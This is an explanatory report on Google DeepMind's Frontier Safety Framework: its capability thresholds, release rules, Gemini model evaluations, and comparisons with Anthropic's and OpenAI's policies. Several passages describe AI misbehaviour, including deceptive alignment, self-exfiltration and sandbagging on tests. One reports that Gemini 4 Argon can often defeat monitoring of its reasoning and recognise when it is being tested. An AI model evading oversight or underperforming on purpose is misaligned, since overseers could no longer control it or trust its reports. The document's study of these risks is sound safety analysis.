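# Critical Capability Levels in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

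## What is a Critical Capability Level, and which ones has Google defined?

A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a threshold that Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, uses to judge when an AI model has become capable enough to threaten severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. CCLs are the core of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published rules for detecting and mitigating severe risks from its most capable models, above all the Gemini family. The term dates from May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such documents, lists twelve developers that have published one, and these policies also share the use of thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, Google was the third frontier company to adopt such a framework.

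The thresholds let a developer identify in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous. This matters because safeguards take time to build and nobody can recall a model once its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) have leaked. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the severe risks they had in mind were beyond the reach of models at the time, and that they wanted to prepare before that changed. They planned first to name the dangerous abilities, then to test for them often enough to get some notice before a model acquired one, and to apply mitigations when the tests gave warning. Mitigations are safeguards either on the use of a model or against theft of its weights.

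### From a path to harm to a threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines a CCL as a level of capability at which a model or system, "absent mitigation measures", "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". The threshold applies to the model without safeguards, so Google can still sell a model that reaches a CCL if it judges the model's safeguards sufficient. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the company said that it had chosen its levels conservatively and did not know how far they would translate into real-world harm.

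To define a Critical Capability Level, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for each path. It makes sense to set the threshold at this minimum because a higher one could miss models capable of contributing to the harm, while a lower one would impose safeguards on models that can't cause it.

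Cyber attacks are the best illustration because Google has described its method for them. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff studied ten or more of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, data theft, state espionage and worms. They split each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target, through building and delivering the malicious code, to the attacker's final actions inside the network. One or two specialists per attack estimated the cost of each phase, and Google estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

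Suppose an attack costs $1 million, including $20,000 to deliver the code and $500,000 to exploit the target's weaknesses. A model that automates all of the delivery saves the attacker 2%, while one that automates half of the exploitation work saves 25%, which may change who can afford the attack. A threshold should therefore cover an ability that removes an expensive obstacle, regardless of how impressive it looks on a benchmark.

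Google DeepMind derived its other levels more loosely. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, it drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists, and called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because historical data was lacking. For manipulation, staff separated harm to a person's autonomy from the economic, physical or political damage that may follow, and included only the latter in the framework's scope. For AI research, they did not model harm quantitatively. They had four main worries: malicious actors building dangerous models more easily, developers relying on AI assistants that subtly subvert their work, a destabilizing concentration of power, and progress too fast for institutions to keep up with. None of these has a historical record from which to estimate harm, so Google set the AI research levels where it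 judged holistically that stronger mitigations were needed. The evidence behind the CCLs therefore varies considerably, and even the cyber level relies on estimates by one or two people per case.

### The levels in force

Version 3.1 has five CCLs. Three concern misuse, and two concern machine learning research and development (ML R&D), where the danger is that AI speeds up or takes over the development of more powerful AI. In April 2026, Google added two lower levels, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for risks of significant but not severe harm. In the table, "uplift" means the extra ability a model gives someone trying to cause harm.

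| Level | What it means for a model to reach it | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| CCL: CBRN uplift 1 | In Google's reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| CCL: Cyber uplift 1 | It helps with high-impact cyber attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| CCL: Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | In particular high-stakes settings, it can shift people's beliefs and behavior so systematically and so far that severe added harm is a reasonable expectation | Level 2+ |
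| CCL: ML R&D acceleration 1 | Its use has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
| CCL: ML R&D automation 1 | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Level 4 |
| TCL: CBRN uplift | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | None fixed |
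| TCL: Stealth and situational awareness | It understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without added safeguards, Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | None fixed |

Google measures uplift against what an attacker could do without generative AI, using search engines, textbooks and human help. A model can therefore reach a misuse CCL even if it offers an attacker nothing beyond what a competitor's model already offers. Google may still consider the competitor's model later, when it weighs the residual risk (the risk that remains once the planned mitigations are in place).

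The security levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research institute, which grades protection by the kind of attacker it has to keep out. They matter because anyone who has a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level and leaves the concrete measures open. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) lists ordinary good practices that level 2 might include: access controls, authentication, physical security, secure storage, and detection of suspicious activity. Level 2+, Google's own addition to the scale, builds on level 2 with defenses such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, and round-the-clock incident response, which protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Another aim at level 3 is that no one can access the weights alone. Level 4 may add isolation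 of the weights and stronger protection of data centers.

Google weighs security against slower innovation, so it does not recommend the highest security level for every capability. It acknowledges that state hackers might well want to steal a model at the cyber level, but recommends only security level 2+ because automated defense and social adaptation could reduce the effects of a theft. For acceleration, it expects the speed-up to come from models built into a company's workflows, which would make the weights alone less valuable to a thief. For automation, it accepts substantial drawbacks, because a thief with enough computing power could quickly develop far more capable systems. These recommendations are for the whole field, and Google expects them to do little good if only some developers follow them.

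The markers sit on one scale of rising capability, which is clearest in the CBRN domain. The TCL is the lowest. The CCL appears to be well above it, since the TCL marks significant harm and the CCL marks severe harm. An alert threshold sits slightly below the CCL, and a model that crosses it may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Google judges a model's position mainly through expert assessment and early warning evaluations, which test for the dangerous capability in question. Because the alert threshold is a safety margin, a model can cross it without reaching the CCL, as Gemini 3 Pro did in cyber.

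The cyber and manipulation domains have no TCL. In the domain that combines ML R&D with misalignment (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend), the TCL concerns stealth and self-knowledge, while the CCLs concern research ability. Google treats these as tiers of one risk, but they are different skills, and a model could in principle gain one well before the other.

### Severity without a number, and a level that looks backward

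In version 3.1, Google does not quantify "severe" in deaths, money or probability. It does not quantify "significant" either, so the border between a TCL and a CCL is a matter of judgment. Earlier versions were more specific. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gave a threefold gain in the pace of algorithmic progress as its example for AI research. In version 2.0, the research level gave "2x" the rates of 2020 to 2024 as an example, the cyber uplift level specified a cost reduction of "an order of magnitude or more", and the CBRN level referred to a "mass casualty event". Version 3.0 contains none of these.

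Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the new definitions were sharper and meant to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance. This is partly reasonable, because a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack describes ability, while the resulting harm depends on who would use that ability and how well the targets defend themselves. Google DeepMind likewise says that its newer method assesses added real-world harm more directly and relies less on capability in isolation. A precise death toll might also suggest more knowledge than anyone has, given how uncertain Google admits its CBRN estimates are. However, an outsider with the published definition and a set of test scores can no longer work out whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level.

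A model reaches the acceleration level only after it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. The automation level depends on what a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. Version 2.0 used the phrase "can or has been used" for the acceleration level, which would have covered a capable model before its effect on AI progress showed.

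Google DeepMind treats its own rate of progress as evidence of what its models can contribute to AI research, because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that research than it does. By contrast, tests for dangerous biology or hacking skills have to be conservative, because outsiders might work harder than Google's testers to draw those skills out of a model. This difference is a good reason to use Google's track record as evidence, but it does not explain why Google had to remove the word "can". Any advance notice of this CCL now has to come from the alert threshold.

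### Four editions

Google published version 1.0 on May 17, 2024, with seven CCLs in four domains. The two biology levels covered helping a non-expert develop a known threat and helping an expert develop a novel one. The two cyber levels covered fully automating opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organizations and helping an amateur carry out a sophisticated attack. The two AI research levels covered accelerating the research and fully automating it. The autonomy level covered a model that could acquire resources by itself and keep extra copies of itself running on rented hardware. Google had its own security levels, numbered 0 to 4, but had not yet matched them to the CCLs. It aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later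 versions have no such timetable.

Version 2.0 followed on February 4, 2025. Google expanded the biology domain to cover all CBRN risks, with a single CCL, and replaced its own security scale with a recommended RAND level for each misuse CCL. It also added two CCLs for deceptive alignment, meaning AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. At the lower level, a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that it could realistically do this, and Google proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, that monitoring is no longer sufficient, and Google listed mitigations as future work.

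Google dropped the autonomy domain from this edition, and no later edition has a CCL for a model that sustains copies of itself. Version 2.0 kept the word in narrower levels for autonomous cyber attacks and autonomous AI research. Version 3.0 has no cyber autonomy level, and its research level uses the word "automation" instead. Google still addresses parts of the original concern elsewhere. It lists agency among the general capabilities that its risk assessments must cover, and it notes that protecting the weights also guards against a model exfiltrating itself.

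Version 3.0, dated September 22, 2025, added harmful manipulation to the list. Google also moved ML R&D from the misuse domain into its own, reasoning that models able to speed up research could weaken human control even without a malicious user. The deceptive alignment CCLs remained as misalignment CCLs, but Google DeepMind called them exploratory and "intended for illustration only". It set no criteria for accepting the risk, so a model could have reached one of these CCLs without triggering any rule on release.

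Version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026, removed that oddity. The lower misalignment CCL became the stealth and situational awareness TCL, with almost the same wording, and the higher one was not replaced. Although TCLs concern significant rather than severe harm, the threshold has more practical effect than before, because reaching it now requires Google to periodically assess the residual risk. The two ML R&D CCLs now cover misalignment on a severe scale.

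The other substantial changes were the CBRN TCL and the increase from security level 2 to 2+ for all three misuse CCLs. Google barely changed its published reasons for those security levels. It still argues in the CBRN entry that the actors who would gain most are unlikely to be formidable thieves, even though the new level is designed with well-resourced thieves in mind. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts six changes in all and classes the remaining three, which include a glossary and a description of internal governance, as editorial. All four editions have had seven levels in total, though only five of them are now CCLs.

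Version 3.1 appears to be the latest edition. Google DeepMind's safety page lists four editions, ending with 3.1, and Rijo reported on September 23, 2026 that it was still the newest. Google evaluated its latest frontier model against both CCLs and TCLs in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). The summary that thezvi quotes from that report in *Gemini 4 Argon* uses version 3.1's level names.

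## What does Google do when a model nears or reaches a level, and which Gemini models have?

Google tests a new frontier model before releasing it outside the company, compares the results with the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had not reached the cyber CCL. It was less sure about Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

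### When Google has to test

Under version 3.1 of the framework, Google conducts a full test, called a critical capability assessment, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. A later version of the same model needs another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. To find out whether it does, staff look at the version's size, origin and benchmark scores after each round of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. They may also run a lighter set of the dangerous-capability tests.

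Whether Google must do a full assessment therefore depends largely on what counts as a new model. Google treats two versions as one model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. If the two share a training run, today's rules would require a full assessment of 3.1 Pro only if Google thought the improvement could change its earlier verdict.

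Google's governance function can approve a release to only a few trusted testers without the assessment, provided it would find the remaining risk acceptable even if the model had reached a level.

Version 1.0's timetable called for a new test when training compute and algorithmic efficiency had together increased sixfold. A developer would have reached that point by tripling its compute and doubling the efficiency of its algorithms, whether or not it planned to sell the resulting model. Version 3.1 lets Google choose when to test, and Google may test more often if it decides that progress is reducing its safety margin.

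The newer rule is better for releases that come close together. Two new models released a month apart would each need an assessment, while a three-month timetable could miss the second. The rule is worse for models that Google uses only internally. Google says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", but version 3.1 sets no point at which it must fully assess such a model. This gap is awkward for the AI research CCLs, because a model that speeds up AI research would do so inside the company first.

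### From early warning to response plan

The early warning evaluations test the threat scenarios that Google used to derive its levels. Google tries to give the model the help a determined user would give it, such as extra computing time and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). Without this help, a test could understate what an attacker could do with the model. Google also draws on expert judgment, outside evaluations and, after release, evidence from incidents.

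Only the CCLs have alert thresholds. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL, analyzes the risk, and draws up a response plan. Most plans center on mitigations, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may just be to move the alert threshold. This is sensible, because an alert that every new model triggers is useless as a warning. But version 3.1 gives no values for the alert thresholds and does not require Google to announce changes to them, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a change made a threshold more accurate or just more lenient.

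If the model has reached a CCL or TCL, Google develops and tests safeguards for that capability. For misuse, these may include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, suspending accounts, verifying users and patching jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around its refusals. For AI research and misalignment, Google may also limit what the model can access and audit what it does.

Staff then estimate the residual risk. They consider how well the safeguards held up against attack, how many people will get the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and how likely someone is to bypass or disable the safeguards. A TCL requires only this assessment, while a CCL also requires a safety case, which is a reviewable argument that the severe risk is now acceptable.

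"The appropriate governance function" makes the final decision. Version 3.1 mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with a route for escalation, but does not name the body or the people who decide. Material changes to a safety case after release go back to the same function.

### The release rules

The conditions for release depend on the level that the model has reached.

| Level reached | Where Google must judge the deployment mitigations adequate | Safety case | Security for the weights |
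|---|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No | No requirement tied to a level |
| CBRN TCL | External release | No | A level that Google judges adequate |
| Misuse CCL | External release | Yes | Level 2+, or another level that Google judges adequate |
| AI research CCL | External release and high-risk internal use | Yes | Level 3 or 4, or another level that Google judges adequate |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | External release and high-risk internal use | No | A level that Google judges adequate |

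For a misuse CCL, Google's employees can use the model before anyone has judged the deployment mitigations adequate. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of insider misuse. Those safeguards don't address risks from the model itself or from AI research speeding up unmanageably, so for the other CCLs, the requirement for adequate mitigations also applies to high-risk internal use. Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research.

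The deployment conditions allow Google to keep training a model that has reached any CCL, including the one for fully automated AI research. The security condition has no exemption for models still in development, which makes sense because a model can be stolen long before its release.

For the stealth TCL, Google can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make its abilities dangerous.

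Google does not define "acceptable" risk numerically. It considers deployment mitigations adequate when the evidence suggests that the release adds an acceptably small amount to the likelihood of harm. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants mitigations to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

### When rivals' models count

For a misuse level, Google may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. Suppose a competitor already sells a model that has reached the cyber CCL and refuses few dangerous requests. An attacker who fails to get help from Gemini can use the competitor's model instead, so releasing Gemini adds less risk than if it were the only such model. Google could then release Gemini with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise need.

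This is correct about marginal risk, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. A second capable model also gives attackers another set of safeguards to probe. The clause affects only what Google has to do about a CCL, not whether Gemini has reached it. Google does not list rivals' models among the factors for deployment mitigations at the AI research levels, though the factors it lists are only examples.

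The security exception is wider. It covers every CCL and lets Google accept less than the recommended security level if its existing security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. Google can also decide that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks, in which case the weights no longer need protection from theft. So Google can depart from its recommended levels when it has a reason, even though it describes them as the minimum appropriate for the whole field.

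DeepMind has said it implemented security level 2, as its framework recommended, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay calls this credible, though DeepMind gave no justification. The recommendation for misuse CCLs has since risen to level 2+, which DeepMind's statement does not cover.

If a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google also "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate governments.

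### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Gemini 3 models

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 before publishing a safety report on it, as Fortune (2025) noted. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the tests that Google eventually reported. For CBRN risks, Google used SecureBio's virology questions, FutureHouse's LAB-Bench questions on practical biology research, and the WMDP questions, which measure knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. It used its own challenges for cyber risks and RE-Bench, a collection of machine learning research tasks, for autonomy.

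Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed none of the CCLs in these areas. On CBRN, it found that the model gave detailed technical knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and that Gemini models were improving with each generation, but that none of them "consistently or completely enables progress through key bottleneck stages". Google relied on this finding rather than a pass mark. This criterion is better than a quiz score because a model can answer many questions about a weapon and still be of little use at the step where most attempts fail, but it is harder for anyone outside Google to check.

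Version 3.0 of the framework was in force by the time of Gemini 3 Pro. Using its analysis of attack costs, Google judged that the model had passed the cyber alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in a tracker of companies' published terms, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and that mitigations were still active. Google dated that model's card February 19, 2026.

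Under the current rules, that verdict would require Google to assess how close the model was and write a response plan, but would not require a safety case. The alert seems to have given useful notice. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to November 18, 2025, a little over ten months before Google introduced Argon.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google introduced Argon on September 30, 2026, and at first gave it only to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, the company was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. On October 13, Google updated the model card, and Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

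Accounts of the result vary. In the executive summary of the safety report, which thezvi quotes, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". It named the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the stealth and situational awareness TCL. This is a weaker claim than saying that Argon has reached, or even may have reached, those levels. It also concerns the model without its safeguards, as the definition of a CCL requires.

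In cyber, Argon succeeded in all 12 simulated attack scenarios, a large jump from the previous generation's five. Because the score is perfect, it can't show how much more the model could do. But a simulation may lack the alert defenders a real attacker would have to get past. The result makes it hard to argue that Argon is safely below the CCL, but it doesn't prove that Argon would make severe attacks affordable to more people.

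For biology, Google used red teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from the model. Its safety report also covers fixed question sets, independent outside testing, and the possibility that Argon recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. The concern in the executive summary is about information, and Google did not say there that Argon might be approaching the level for chemical, radiological or nuclear threats.

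Argon also solved 14 of 15 challenges in stealth and situational awareness. These tests measure ability, so a high score does not mean that the model wants to escape supervision. thezvi reports that Argon's written reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring of that reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so somewhat reduces its performance on hard tasks. thezvi also reports that Argon is much better than earlier models at recognizing that it is being tested, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects its behavior.

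The AI research results were more reassuring. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although it was automating some components of the work with humans still involved. Automating part of a project may speed up the whole only slightly. If coding takes up 20% of a research project and a model makes it instantaneous, the project still needs 80% of the original time, so it goes only 1.25 times as fast. Since the acceleration CCL depends on AI progress actually having sped up, this finding is direct evidence that Argon had not reached it. Google's executive summary listed the thresholds that it could not rule out Argon approaching, and the list did not include the two AI research CCLs or the manipulation CCL.

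### What the rules require for Argon

Version 3.1 has rules for models that have reached a level and for models that have not, but no separate rule for when Google can't tell whether a model has reached one.

If "approaching" a CCL is taken literally, Google only has to do what the alert threshold requires, which is to assess how close the model is and draw up a response plan. Gemini 3 Pro was already in that position in cyber, so this reading makes Argon seem like a smaller change than the "significant step up in capability" Google describes. If Google instead treats Argon as having reached the cyber and CBRN CCLs, it needs a residual risk assessment, a safety case and approval before external release, along with security level 2+ or a reason to accept something else.

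Even on the lenient reading, Google must do more than write a plan. A model close to the CBRN CCL should already have passed the lower TCL. In that case, Google must assess the residual biological risk and approve it before external release, but it doesn't need a safety case. The definition of the stealth TCL already includes doubt, because a model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google's statement that it can't rule out Argon approaching this level therefore adds a second layer of uncertainty. If Argon has reached this TCL, Google must assess the misalignment risk periodically, and the assessments must cover high-risk internal use.

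Google did more than the literal reading requires, and put mitigations in place because of the rise in capability. According to thezvi's summary, these include filtered training data, classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and action against abusive accounts. Google also built a platform for monitoring agents, and says it avoids training the model directly against its monitors because this could teach the model to hide its reasoning. Google also reports testing the misuse safeguards for coverage and resistance to jailbreaks in cyber, chemistry and biology, and assessing the risk of losing control of its models as a whole. A residual risk assessment needs this kind of evidence. It would be safer to treat a level as reached whenever the tests can't rule it out, but the framework leaves that choice to Google.

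The trusted-access program shows how flexible the deployment rules are. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes a statement from Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, saying that trusted defenders and Google's internal teams would get Argon without cyber guardrails. For the outside defenders, Google therefore guards against cyber misuse mainly by choosing who gets access. Version 3.1 permits this because it lets Google consider the scope of a deployment. The cyber CCL sets no deployment condition for Google's own teams, but the stealth TCL might, because Google lists building internal security infrastructure as an example of high-risk internal use.

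Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reported on October 29 that the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, would also go to cyber defenders first, with safeguards that build on Argon's. Without guardrails, Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of determining whether attackers could exploit them. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its general release on November 10, less than six weeks after Argon's debut. Version 3.1 required a full assessment before that release if Carbon came from a new foundational training run. If Carbon shares Argon's training run, Google had to conduct one only if it believed that Carbon's gains could undermine its case for accepting Argon's risk.

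## How do Critical Capability Levels differ from Anthropic's and OpenAI's levels?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish their own rules for dangerous capabilities. Their levels refer to different things from Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a capability threshold in one domain, such as cyber attacks. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic applies to its models. OpenAI defines two grades of capability, High and Critical, separately for each domain it tracks.

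Anthropic's counterpart to a CCL is a capability threshold that requires safeguards. An ASL is closer to what Google calls mitigations.

### What an AI Safety Level is now

Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion. Until October 2024, it used "ASL" for models as well as safeguards, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anyone who learned the term before then could reasonably think of an ASL as a grade of model.

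Anthropic has since changed the requirements of an ASL without changing any model's capabilities. In May 2025, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, because it thought large-scale biological misuse was more likely to result from a jailbreak that many people could use than from a stolen model. Google, by contrast, raised the recommended security for its misuse CCLs in April 2026, partly because of insiders.

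Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The company found it too rigid to define future ASLs as lists of controls, so it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the safety of its systems. It still uses "ASL" to name the protections it already has in place. ASL-3 includes classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security controls.

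Two of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's policy concern chemical and biological weapons. At the lower one, CB-1, a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. At the higher one, CB-2, a model can replace the scarce specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic uses the ASL-3 protections at both thresholds, so a model's ASL can stay the same when it crosses the higher one. At CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend these protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

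The CB-2 wording dates from May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording covered assistance to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. The change looks substantive, because a model that saved such a team a year of work could plausibly have met the old wording but would meet the new one only if it could substitute for the specialist.

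Anthropic's other two thresholds concern misalignment and research. The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and autonomy to plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. It depends on both how people use a model and what the model can do. The research threshold covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber attacks, manipulation, or nuclear and radiological weapons.

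### OpenAI's two grades

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has High and Critical levels in three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. For example, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It reaches Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

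Unlike Google, OpenAI defines "severe" harm numerically: an event must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It also requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it dropped persuasion from its framework because the risk did not meet its criteria. Google also expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly, but it kept an exploratory CCL for manipulation.

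The latest edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be Version 2, dated April 15, 2025. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18, 2026 that a rewrite was under way, after a model called Astra had come close to the Critical cyber level. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that Astra had reached that level, apparently before the rewrite was ready.

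OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of November 18, describes some of the company's newer practices. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches outside customers. OpenAI has also adopted safety cases, which Google requires at its CCLs, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. These practices go beyond version 2, but OpenAI can change them more easily than a formal framework.

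### The rules side by side

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | CBRN weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber, AI self-improvement |
| What a threshold depends on | For misuse, the severe harm that the model's help would add; for AI research, the work it automates or speeds up | Whom the model could help or replace, and how much people rely on it | What the model can do, or help someone do |
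| Release | Safety case and internal approval at a CCL | ASL-3 or better for chemical and biological risks, and a published risk analysis for a significantly more capable model | Sufficient safeguards at High for biology and cyber, and at Critical in every domain |
| Internal use | Approval for high-risk uses at the AI research CCLs | Published analysis within 30 days if a model poses much greater misalignment or research risks | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale use at High in cyber, and safeguards during development at Critical |
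| Security | Level 2+, 3 or 4, or another level that Google judges adequate | ASL-3 for chemical and biological risks; Anthropic recommends roughly RAND level 4 to the industry for CB-2 and automated research | A defined standard for High, but none for Critical in version 2 |
| Must work pause? | Development need not, but release must wait for approval | Sometimes, for models past the automated research threshold | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
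| Effect of rivals' conduct | Can justify weaker safeguards and security | Can end a duty to delay | Can justify weaker safeguards, if they remain stronger than the rival's |

OpenAI has the clearest duty to stop, but it also decides what would end the pause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objected that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. It also argued that the framework is not much of a commitment because it includes too little about how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

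Anthropic's duty to delay covers only models past the automated research threshold, so a biological capability alone never triggers it. The duty also depends on Anthropic's competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it must delay until its own safety measures match theirs.

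If Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, neither condition holds and it may continue, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the policy's aims, adds that a voluntary pause was never one of the core goals.

OpenAI's clause on rivals is stricter than Google's. Before it lowers its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparable model with weaker safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. For Google, matching the security that others apply to similar models can be enough. However, OpenAI's internal safety advisers consider the risk from rivals' models whenever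 they judge its safeguards, so those models could influence a decision without an announcement.

Anthropic relies more on procedure. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

### Cyber: GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Astra, which OpenAI released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model that the company rated Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that level. It confirmed the rating less than four weeks later, after more tests.

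OpenAI rates a model Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Critical describes what a model can do by itself, while Google's cyber CCL depends on how much severe harm a model's help would add. Google said only that it could not rule out Argon approaching this CCL, which doesn't place Argon on OpenAI's scale.

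A model that cuts the cost of major ransomware attacks by 90% but needs a skilled person to guide every step might reach Google's CCL, but it would not reach OpenAI's Critical level. A model that finds unknown flaws in hardened systems by itself would reach the Critical level. However, if defenders were using similar models to fix those flaws first, Google might conclude that the model added too little harm to reach the CCL.

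A model could reach Google's cyber CCL without reaching OpenAI's cyber level, or the reverse. We can't infer from Argon's perfect score in simulated attacks what grade OpenAI would have given it, or from Astra's grade whether it would reach Google's CCL. A Claude model with the same skills would get no cyber rating under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Neither a Critical rating nor a CCL prevents a release, however, and both companies limited early access to their models. On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialized model that it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Google had likewise started by giving Argon to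 trusted defenders.

### Biology: Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon

Anthropic's CB-1 is the nearest match to Google's CBRN CCL, since both concern people without exceptional resources. Google has had no separate counterpart to Anthropic's CB-2 since it merged its biology levels in 2025. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the CBRN CCL, because of the biological information the model might provide.

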